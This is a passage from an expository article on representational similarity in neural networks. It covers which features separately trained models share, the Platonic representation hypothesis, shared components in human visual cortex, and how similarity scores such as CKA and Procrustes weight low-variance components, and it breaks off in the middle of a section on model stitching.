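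Not every layer has a few dominant directions to begin with. In the final layer of Pythia-70M, another small language model, Quemy needed 309 of 512 directions to reach 90% of the variance, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most to the output. Delisle and Tan measured the share of the first principal component throughout the larger Pythia-160M:

| Stage of the network | Trained | Untrained |
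|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the input to the first layer) | 5% | 4–5% |
| Layer 2 | 59% | 4–5% |
| Layer 4 | 93% | 4–5% |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 4–5% |
| After final normalisation | 6% | 4% |

In this model, training concentrates the variance in a few features, so the concentration cannot simply come from redundancy in the input. It largely disappears before the readout, so a few features carry most of the variance in the middle layers but not in the final representation.

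A feature's variance is a better guide to whether later training will use it. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their small networks' representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied more on the easy one as both became more reliable. This fits the learning-speed calculation, since a new classifier learns from the larger signal first, and if that signal is reliable, little error remains for the smaller one to correct.

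The share of variance each feature takes up also affects how similar two networks look. Lampinen and colleagues compared their networks with representational similarity analysis, which measures how well the distances between inputs in one representation match those in another. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. The networks trained on the same hard tasks computed the same functions, but they could represent the intermediate steps differently.

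In their later account, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the similarity that researchers often find between systems may come mainly from the easiest features, which would dominate every representation whether or not they matter most to the computation. They also consider a more optimistic possibility, that a task has a limited number of efficient solutions and learning tends to find the same ones.

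## Which features do separately trained models share?

In the unit-matching experiment by Li and colleagues, some units had near-perfect counterparts in another network and others had none. This seems to fit the explanation's prediction that networks share a core of features and each have others of their own, but the experiment can't show whether the shared units carried more variance. The researchers matched units by correlation, which ignores how strongly a unit responds, so a weakly responding unit can have a perfect match while a strongly responding one has none.

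A unit in one network may have no close match in another even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues matched units between networks in two ways, one that allowed several units to share the same best match and one that gave each unit a different partner. The two methods mostly agreed on the well-matched units, but where they differed, the one-to-one matches were often much worse. They suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. They also found groups of units that covered the same small set of directions in both networks, although the individual units differed.

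### Common features and rare ones

Jiang and colleagues compared principal components instead of units, which avoids the problem with the sixth face unit. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on random subsets of 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. They then looked for shared features in three steps:

1. They ran the test images through each network and kept the top principal components of its last hidden layer.
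2. They correlated each component with the components of the other networks and grouped those whose correlation, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold. Each group counts as one feature.
3. They divided each component's values by the largest one, and counted the feature as present in an image if the result exceeded a second threshold.

The features had a long-tailed distribution, with a few appearing in thousands of images and most in far fewer. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Images that nearly all the networks classified correctly tended to contain few features, while images the networks disagreed on contained more, especially uncommon ones.

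Any two networks shared only about 4 to 14 of their 50 features. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and nine directions are enough to separate ten class averages, so the shared features may represent little more than the classes. If so, they probably have high variance, since most of the variance in a trained classifier's last layer usually lies between classes. This is a guess, because the analysis ranks features by how many images contain them rather than by variance.

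To explain these patterns, Jiang and colleagues built a simple model of data with two classes. A "dominant" image contains a few features from a small, common pool. A "rare" image contains more features, but from a large pool of uncommon ones. A network has room for a fixed number of features and learns them in proportion to their frequency. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses.

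Suppose each class has 20 dominant features and 180 rare ones, and a network learns 7 of the dominant features and 3 of the rare ones. A dominant image contains 5 dominant features. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 dominant features, and 1,287 of them include none that the network learned. The network has to guess on those images, which are about 8% of dominant images, and it gets 96% of all dominant images right. A rare image contains 10 rare features, and 84% of the time the network has learned none of them, so it gets only 58% of rare images right. If 70% of images are dominant, overall accuracy is about 84%.

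A second network that learns the same number of features also scores 84%. On average, it shares 7 of the first network's 20 dominant features (35%) but only 3 of its 180 rare ones (less than 2%). Under the same rules, networks with equal test scores could get very different scores after a shift in the data. If the same rare feature is the only feature in every new image, a network that has learned it scores 100% and one that hasn't scores 50%. If the new images contain many different rare features, the networks will classify some images differently but get similar scores.

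Jiang and colleagues also tested a prediction of the model. On many image tasks, two networks agree with each other about as often as each is right. According to the model, merging classes should preserve this match, but dividing the images in a way that changes the balance of common and rare features should disturb it. The gap between agreement and accuracy stayed at 4 or 5 points when the researchers merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two, three or five, but ranged from 5 to 10 points when they sorted the images into five groups by how blue each image was.

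This is decent evidence that networks share common features and differ on uncommon ones. It isn't evidence about low-variance features, because "dominant" here means frequent. The researchers divided each component by its own largest value, so two components could count as equally frequent even if one had a hundred times the variance of the other. The analysis also leaves out the 462 smallest of the 512 components in a standard ResNet-18's last hidden layer, which is where most of the low-variance features would be.

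Matching components one at a time can also exaggerate the differences between networks. Suppose two networks both represent features A and B, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane of A and B are then equally good principal components, so the analysis might return A and B for one network and A + B and A − B for the other. Each component from one network would have an absolute correlation of about 0.71 with each component from the other. With a threshold of 0.8, no components would match, even though the networks' representations are identical. Small components often have nearly equal variances, so this problem is probably worst for them.

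### Are the shared features the large ones?

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared networks' weights instead of their activations. They used VGG networks, an older design that slides small filters across an image. For each layer, they computed the eigenvectors of the filters' covariance, meaning the spatial patterns along which the filters vary most. From the second layer onwards, much the same leading patterns appeared at every depth. They also appeared with three filter sizes and three sets of images, and even in a network trained on random labels.

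The researchers then held these patterns fixed and studied the remaining weights, which combine the outputs of different filters. Because units are arranged randomly in each network, they first rotated one network's representation to match the other's as closely as possible, then applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights. The leading eigenvectors were very similar in two networks that differed only in their random initial weights. They were also similar in networks trained on two non-overlapping sets of ImageNet classes, though less so in the layers nearest the output.

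In these networks, the shared directions are the ones along which the weights vary most. The next layer responds strongly to activity along these directions, but that activity may be large or small. Guth and Ménard also describe the final weights as a learned part plus a random part, which comes mostly from the starting weights. The learned part occupies few directions, and keeping only those directions barely reduces the network's accuracy. The low-variance part of the weights therefore does differ between seeds, but much of it may be noise that training never removed. Their overall similarity score leaves this part out. For a layer with as many inputs as outputs, the score excludes every direction whose weight variance is less than four times its starting value, so it could miss a small learned feature.

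In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues report the most direct test of whether shared features are the large ones. They ran 162 vision models with different designs, training tasks and training data on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer just before the output, then broke the resulting table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same ones.

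To measure how universal a dimension is, the researchers paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, measured how well the scores of each pair matched, and averaged the results. They corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. The resulting universality scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Perfect agreement would be 1, but even repeated analyses of the same model typically reached only about 0.84. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension was in the most universal quarter and at least one was in the least universal quarter.

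The researchers also asked people to look at the photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and judge what they had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a kind of object or a concept, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a visual similarity. When people could interpret a model-specific dimension, it tended to reflect visual properties such as colour or texture. A test without human judges produced consistent results. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

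Mahner and colleagues found that models mostly share the kind of object and differ more on its appearance. The invented cow and camel networks, by contrast, shared the colour of the ground and differed on the finer signal. The photographs in the study show objects up close, so a background such as grass was less likely to dominate. However, when the researchers repeated the analysis on photographs of cluttered scenes, the ranking of models by universality stayed roughly the same (a rank correlation of 0.81).

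Model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones did. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining 49 accounted for the model's table of similarities. The rank correlation between this loss and the dimension's universality was only 0.08 within a typical model and 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions.

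This is a problem for claim 2, that separately trained networks share their dominant features, but it may not refute it. All 50 dimensions come from a method that extracts the main structure in the similarities, so the comparison is between large features and somewhat smaller ones, and the smallest features are missing here too. The models also differed in far more than their seeds. Two copies of one model trained from different seeds might share all their large features even if two unrelated models do not.

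### Agreement further down the list

To test whether models agree less on components with less variance, researchers can compare the models on their largest components and then add smaller ones. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this as a check on another result in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, using photographs and their captions with 25 vision models and 19 language models. Their main measure compares displacements, the arrows from one input to another in a representation. If the arrow from a photograph of a dog to one of a cat points the same way in two models, the score for that pair is 1, and if the arrows are at right angles, it is 0.

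Before comparing two models, the researchers kept a fixed number of principal components from each and rescaled them to equal variance, a step known as whitening. They then rotated one representation to fit the other on half of the data, and measured the scores on the other half. The average depended on how many components they kept:

| Components kept | Two vision models | Two language models | One of each |
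|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Agreement is higher among the leading components, as the explanation predicts, but it declines gradually. Whitening gives every component equal weight, so each score is roughly an average over components. If the first 100 components of two vision models average 0.61 and all 500 average 0.45, the last 400 must average about 0.41. For two language models, the last 400 average about 0.70. These figures are rough, because the best rotation changes with the number of components, and a feature can rank high in one model and low in another. Even so, they don't appear to show a sharp split between leading components that the models share and later ones that are unique to each model.

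Shang and colleagues also divided the whitened space into the directions on which the models agree most (the shared part) and those on which they agree least (the private part). Whitening had already given every direction the same variance, so this division reflects only agreement and can't show whether the shared directions originally had large variance. A linear readout identified the objects in ImageNet photographs better from the shared part than from the same number of private directions.

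One interpretation is that the private part of a model's representation, which the other model doesn't share, reflects that model's special abilities. The evidence is an experiment that combined CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, with DINO, a model trained on images without labels. The score on a test of visual detail rose from 19.3% to 26.0%, so DINO's representation must contain something useful that CLIP lacks or can't easily use. But the combined system received DINO's whole representation and also had a new module for text, so the result doesn't show that the useful information came from the private part.

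### The Platonic hypothesis and agreement by chance

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It states that networks' representations become more similar as the networks become more capable, even if one network processes images and the other processes text. Part of the evidence comes from giving pictures to vision models and captions of the same pictures to language models. More capable language models score as more similar to the vision models.

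*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. More capable models tend to have wider layers, with more units, and width alone raises some similarity scores. If two representations consist of unrelated random numbers, with d units each and n inputs, their expected CKA score is roughly d/(n + d), based on a formula in the paper. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Real representations have more concentrated variance than random numbers, so their chance scores are usually lower, but width still raises them.

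Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the two models' representations were unrelated:

1. Compute the similarity score for the real data, in which row 1 of each table belongs to the same picture and caption, row 2 to the next, and so on.
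2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each picture now goes with a random caption, and compute the score again. Everything else about the two tables stays the same, including their width and the variance of each component.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold.
5. If the real score is below the threshold, report 0. Otherwise, subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold, so that perfect similarity still scores 1.

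For example, if the real score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. When researchers report the best pair of layers, they have to apply the same shuffle to all the layers and take the best pair again each time, so that the threshold accounts for the search across layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Other scores that compare whole representations gave similar results.

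Agreement on nearest neighbours held up much better. This score counts the matches between the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the other. Chance agreement is 10 in 1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the model. The score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. However, the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours, so Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

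*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and does not depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. The paper therefore introduces a global score that does not depend on exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. With 1,024 inputs, each model's tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the proportion that appear in both trees.

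After the same calibration, this score also tended to rise with the models' ability, and all 204 pairs scored above chance. In their paper, You and colleagues conclude that models converge on both local and global relationships, and much less on distances. However, the tree may capture less global structure than its name suggests, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. That may be why the two scores ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

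To test whether models agree on distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39. Local agreement then fell to 39% of its original level and global agreement to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%, but a large drop was inevitable because even a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to almost nothing at that setting. The better evidence is that, as the researchers made the test stricter, agreement rose less and less with the models' ability.

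The high similarity between copies of one network still stands. Gröger et al. and You et al. compared vision models with language models, mainly to test whether similarity grows with ability. But the neighbour results also give evidence about how much models share. If two models shared only one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a picture was taken outdoors, that feature would at best halve the number of candidate neighbours and raise chance agreement from 1% to 2%. To agree on many neighbours, models must share much more than one or two dominant features.

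### Small shared components in the human brain

The strongest evidence that small features can be shared comes from people. In *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) analysed brain scans of people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. The scans measured activity in small blocks of the visual cortex, which processes sight. To compare two people, the researchers used 766 photographs that everyone had seen at least twice. They used some of these photographs to find the rotation that best matched one person's activity to the other's, then used the rest to measure how much variance the two people shared along each direction. Random noise in the scans doesn't repeat from one viewing to the next, so on average it adds nothing to the shared variance.

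The shared variance fell steadily with rank, roughly in proportion to the rank raised to the power −1.5. At rank 100, it was about a thousandth of its value at rank 1, but the researchers could still detect it by averaging over neighbouring ranks. They found shared variance over slightly more than two orders of magnitude in rank, and the number of photographs limited how far they could look. When they matched the same places in two brains without the rotation, they could detect shared variance in only about ten dimensions. Representational similarity analysis, the distance-based comparison that Lampinen and colleagues used, was also sensitive to only a handful of dimensions.

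Two brains can share many small components that a standard comparison would miss. If the same is true of networks, they might share most of the low-variance part of their representations, and their differences in behaviour would need another explanation, such as differences in the readout.

But some of the variance in the brain scans is specific to one person, and Gauthaman and colleagues found that this private variance gradually increased at higher ranks. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, studied individual differences in 43 people who watched four films. The viewers shared variance up to about rank 150, even on a film that the researchers had left out when they aligned the brains. Within each range of ranks, some pairs of people were more alike than others, and the pattern was similar across films.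 This pattern changed from one range to the next, so the smaller components contained individual differences that the larger ones did not.

Some of those differences were related to behaviour. People with more similar activity in dimensions 11 to 100 also described the films more similarly afterwards. After the researchers removed the effect of broader similarities in activity, this remained true in three of the four brain regions, but not in the early visual areas. Low-variance dimensions can therefore be partly shared and partly individual, and the individual part may matter.

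The brain studies can refute a general rule that small components must be private, but they can't settle what happens in artificial networks. People have similar genes, similar brain development and many years of overlapping visual experience, and they aren't trained on one set of labels until the error is small, so the argument that networks stop learning before they reach their smallest features may not apply to people. Each block in the scans also averages over many neurons, which could hide finer differences between people. Participants looked at ordinary photographs and films, so the results don't show whether their small shared components would lead them to the same answers about something unfamiliar.

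## Why can a similarity score be high when small features differ?

In the brain scans, standard comparisons missed small components that two people shared. Comparisons of networks can miss small differences for much the same reason. Most similarity scores give large components more weight than small ones, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) weights them by the square of their variance. A tail feature can therefore differ completely between two networks while barely lowering their CKA.

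### How four scores work

Suppose table X holds one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and table Y holds another network's activations for the same inputs. Researchers first subtract the mean from each column, then multiply the transpose of X by Y. Each entry in the result, XᵀY, measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other.

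The formulas use two measures of the size of a table M. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. N(M) is the sum of M's singular values, the factors by which M stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The squared singular values add up to ‖M‖², so large singular values make up a greater share of ‖M‖² than of N(M).

| Score | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
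| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), mean squared | (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p | Any invertible linear map, including stretching some directions and shrinking others |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance, squared | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N(XᵀY) | Rotation, reflection |
| Normalised Bures similarity | N(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |

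One way to compute CKA is to take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs within each network, which gives a table of similarities among the inputs. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables. CCA finds a direction in each network such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These correlations are called ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and p is the number of units in the smaller network.

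To compute the Procrustes distance, researchers treat each representation as a cloud of points, rotate one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and add up the squared distances between matching points. This sum is the squared Procrustes distance. Researchers usually scale both clouds to size 1 first. The squared Procrustes distance then equals 2 × (1 − Bures similarity), so the two scores rank pairs of networks identically.

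Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks and rewrote it in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of component i in one network, μⱼ is the variance of component j in the other, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between them. The numerator sums over every pair of components. Without the variances, it would be the sum of squared correlations that CCA uses, so CKA is similar to CCA but weights each component by its variance.

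### Changing one component at a time

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far each score falls when a single component changes. It compares a representation with a copy in which random noise of the same variance replaces one principal component. The other components still match perfectly, and with enough inputs, the noise correlates with almost nothing.

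In the CKA formula, a matching component of variance λ contributes λ × λ to the sum on top, so losing component k gives

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For Bures similarity, a matching component contributes a singular value of √λ × √λ, which is λ, so

Bures similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Suppose a representation has three components with variances (eigenvalues) of 10, 1 and 0.1. The variances add up to 11.1 and their squares to 101.01.

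| Component replaced | CKA | Bures similarity | CCA, mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 10 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.667 |
| Variance 1 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.667 |
| Variance 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.667 |

Replacing the smallest component lowers CKA by one part in ten thousand and Bures similarity by almost one part in a hundred. CCA falls by a third whichever component is replaced. Cloos and colleagues also use an angular Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π) × arccos(Bures similarity), which spreads out values close to 1. Replacing the smallest component lowers this score to 0.914. When they made the same replacements in recordings from five experiments on monkeys' brains, the scores closely followed the formulas.

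The gap between the scores grows when the tail contains many components. Suppose one component has 90% of the variance and 100 others have 0.1% each. If two networks share only the large component, their Bures similarity is about 0.90, given enough inputs, but their CKA is about 0.9999. Spreading the tail's variance over more components makes the sum of their squared variances smaller, so differences in the tail affect CKA even less.

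*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compares CKA with the share of variance in one layer's activations that can be reconstructed by rotating and rescaling another layer's activations. The two measures tracked each other closely across many pairs of layers in simple, fully connected networks (R² = 0.937). Such a reconstruction can capture 99% of the variance and still omit a feature that accounts for 0.1% of it.

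### High scores with missing information

Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a representation can score highly without containing the information that matters for a task. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to resemble a recording of a monkey's brain activity more closely. As the similarity score rose, they checked how well a linear readout could recover facts about the monkey's task from the adjusted noise.

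In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and a cue told them whether to judge the colour or the motion. The artificial data reached a CKA near 1 with the real recording, but the readout identified the cue less accurately from the artificial data. Ordinary linear regression, used as a similarity score, had the same problem. No single cut-off separated good scores from bad ones. In a similar experiment, a readout could recover most of the cue information when the score was below 0.5 on one measure, but on another only when the score was almost 1.

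The artificial data matched the largest components first. It matched the smaller ones much sooner when the angular Procrustes score was being raised than when CKA was. Random data with the same variances as the brain recordings gave nearly the same curves, so the order depended mainly on the variances. The optimisation method may also explain part of the order, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that CKA can be high while smaller components remain unmatched, but trained networks might rarely reach a high CKA in this way.

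To compare the scores directly, the researchers tried to create data with chosen combinations of CKA and angular Procrustes. For the one recording they tested, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 does limit the Procrustes error. This makes sense because a CKA of exactly 1 means that the two tables of similarities are identical apart from their scale. But the CKA may have to be very close to 1. In the example with 100 small components, a CKA of 0.9999 went with an angular Procrustes score of only 0.71.

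### Deleting most of BERT's components

Ding and colleagues tested the scores on BERT, the language model from the HANS experiments. They took the last of its 12 layers, which has 768 units, and deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components.

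They counted a change in a score as noticeable if it was at least as large as the average distance between copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds.

| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeds that of a new seed | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA showed a larger change than a new seed causes, only about 23 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a network's activity.

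Deleting a few small components lowers CKA about half as much as replacing them with noise. The CKA between two copies of BERT is therefore roughly what we would expect if they shared only a few dozen of their 768 components. They probably share more than that, because small differences spread across all the components could produce the same score, but CKA alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

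CKA did better when Ding and colleagues compared layers. They expected a layer to resemble the same layer in a copy trained from another seed more than it resembles distant layers in its own network. According to CKA, layer 7 of one copy was closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes made this distinction only for layers four or five apart. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of the other copy than from any other layer in its own network.

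### Can the scores predict failures on unfamiliar data?

A score that responds to small components is useful here only if those components are related to behaviour. Ding and colleagues therefore tested whether networks that scored as more different also differed more in accuracy on unfamiliar data. In each group, they used the network that was most accurate on the unfamiliar data as the reference. They measured how much every other network differed from it in representation and in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two differences. They computed the representations on familiar data only.

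The first group was the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, tested on the part of HANS where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. The second was 100 smaller BERT models that differed in pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, tested on sentence pairs that depend on antonyms or on numbers. The third was 100 small ResNets, tested on CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of damage. The table gives averages over all layers.

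| Unfamiliar data | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10C | 0.06 | 0.06 | Could not compute |

On HANS, the similarity scores help predict a model's performance on sentences that weren't used in the comparison. But the correlation between scores and performance varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In BERT's last layer, it was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.47 for Procrustes and only 0.19 for CKA, as we would expect if the relevant differences were in components that CKA nearly ignores. In layer 7, however, the correlation for CKA was 0.66, slightly higher than for the other two measures, so the larger components in the middle of the network must also differ in ways related to performance on HANS.

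The experiment doesn't show that any of these differences cause the failures. For example, copies that differ in a small component may also differ in their readouts.

None of the scores was much use on the numerical test or on damaged images. For the image networks, the correlation with Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one type of noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among these models, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together. A more basic problem is that if one feature out of hundreds decides what a network does with numbers, a score that adds up all the differences will mostly reflect irrelevant ones, however it weights them.

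### Why not weight all components equally?

CCA gives small components as much weight as large ones, which could make it better at detecting differences in the tail. But small components contain a lot of noise, some of it left over from the random starting weights, and CCA gives that noise full weight too.

Kornblith and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for mean squared CCA, which is about chance, and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA. But in transformers, all the scores did better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

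This test favours scores that ignore small differences between seeds, whether or not those differences matter. The HANS results suggest that some of them matter, so a score that passes the test easily may be ignoring useful information as well as noise.

A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can also fail when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose the two numbers are equal and the activations for the different inputs are linearly independent. The table of activations, X, is then square and has an inverse. Multiplying X by its inverse and then by Y gives Y, for any Y of the same kind, so the score can't distinguish X from Y. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the same is true for wider layers. Layers of image networks often have more units than researchers have images, which is why Ding and colleagues could not compute projection-weighted CCA for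 theirs.

The score becomes unreliable well before that point. Two unrelated sets of random numbers with 512 units each have an expected mean squared CCA of about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, because either set can fit about half of the variation in the other by chance. Calibration of the kind Gröger and colleagues use can remove this inflated baseline but can't restore information that the score has lost.

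Kornblith and colleagues also argue that variance is meaningful because networks learn high-variance directions first and tend to share them. To test this, they took the components of one network's table of similarities and checked whether the other network's table acted on them in the same way. In the 64-unit last hidden layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two tables acted alike on only about the ten largest components, which matches the number of classes.

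This supports the claim that networks share their dominant features, but the method understates how similar small components are. Suppose a small component in one network is almost the same as a component with variance 0.1 in the other (a correlation of 0.995), but also has a correlation of 0.1 with a component of variance 10. Multiplying by the other network's table stretches the part along the large component a hundred times as much as the part along the small one. The result points mostly along the large component, so its cosine with the original direction is only about 0.2.

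### Looking only at selected directions

Another option is to decide in advance which directions matter. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare only the directions that separate two classes, such as cars and boats. For each network, they find the direction that best separates the classes and measure each image's position along it. Then, within each class, they correlate the images' positions in one network with their positions in the other. The score is high if the cars that fall closest to the boats in one network also do so in the other.

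Comparing the directions that best separate the classes in each network should detect a small but useful feature. However, with many units and few images, many noisy directions separate the classes almost equally well, so two networks with the same underlying representation can get a low score. Qian and colleagues therefore keep only the top 25 principal components before they look for the best direction. This removes any useful feature that lies only in the lower-ranked components.

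*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks a table of similarities into separate dimensions and tests each one. The universality scores for vision models come from this approach. In simulations with known answers, comparing whole tables often missed dimensions that contributed little variance, while testing the dimensions separately found them much more reliably. The method works best when the dimensions are fairly distinct and the noise is moderate.

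Even a score that detects every difference would not show which ones affect a network's output. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that respond to compass directions. If the units' preferred directions are north, east, south and west, north and east produce unrelated activity, with a similarity of 0. Turning all four preferences by 45 degrees raises the similarity between north and east to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, so the two networks can behave identically even though their similarities differ.

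### Newer benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity scores on language, image and graph networks. No score did well everywhere. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

Two of the tests compare ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. For BERT models that classify film reviews, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in individual outputs. For ResNet-18 models trained on 100 kinds of ImageNet photographs, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.30. Both tests use familiar data, and CKA still leaves most of the variation between seeds unexplained.

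In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) got better results by comparing several layers at once. They converted each layer's table of similarities into probabilities for a random walk that is more likely to step between similar inputs. They then multiplied the layers' probability tables together and computed CKA on the product. On the two difficult language tests from Ding and colleagues, this method raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. In the newer benchmark, it raised the correlation with accuracy differences between BERT models from −0.06 to 0.43. However, the best choice of layers depended on the test, and the method did worse than ordinary CKA for ResNet-18.

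The improvement on antonyms casts some doubt on the idea that CKA fails there because it neglects small components. If several layers have the same principal components, multiplying their tables also multiplies the components' variances. A component with a tenth of the largest variance in each of three layers would have a thousandth of it in the product, so the new score would neglect small components even more than CKA does. The layers are not identical, and a feature that is small in one may be large in another. But at least some of the missing information seems to have been in other layers.

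*Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that stricter similarity scores, which allow less freedom in aligning two representations, separate families of models more clearly. It doesn't test whether these scores predict behaviour.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues tested more directly whether similarity measures detect which features a network uses. They added artificial clues to the right answer to the training data, and varied how reliable the clues were for different groups of networks. They then compared the networks on data in which the clues were random, and checked whether each measure rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA and Procrustes both scored 1.00 for ResNet-18. For BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes 0.43, while the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. CKA can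 therefore detect that image networks rely on different features, at least when the clue is strong and doesn't predict the right answer in the test data.

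## What does it show when half of one model works inside another?

A similarity score compares two networks' activations without testing whether either network could use the other's. Model stitching tests this by connecting half of one network to half of the other through a map. It can still miss even very large differences between the networks, because the map can translate one feature into another whenever both features predict the same labels.

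### How stitching works

1. Train two networks separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Insert a map that turns the sender's activations into inputs for the receiver. The map is usually affine, which means that each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.
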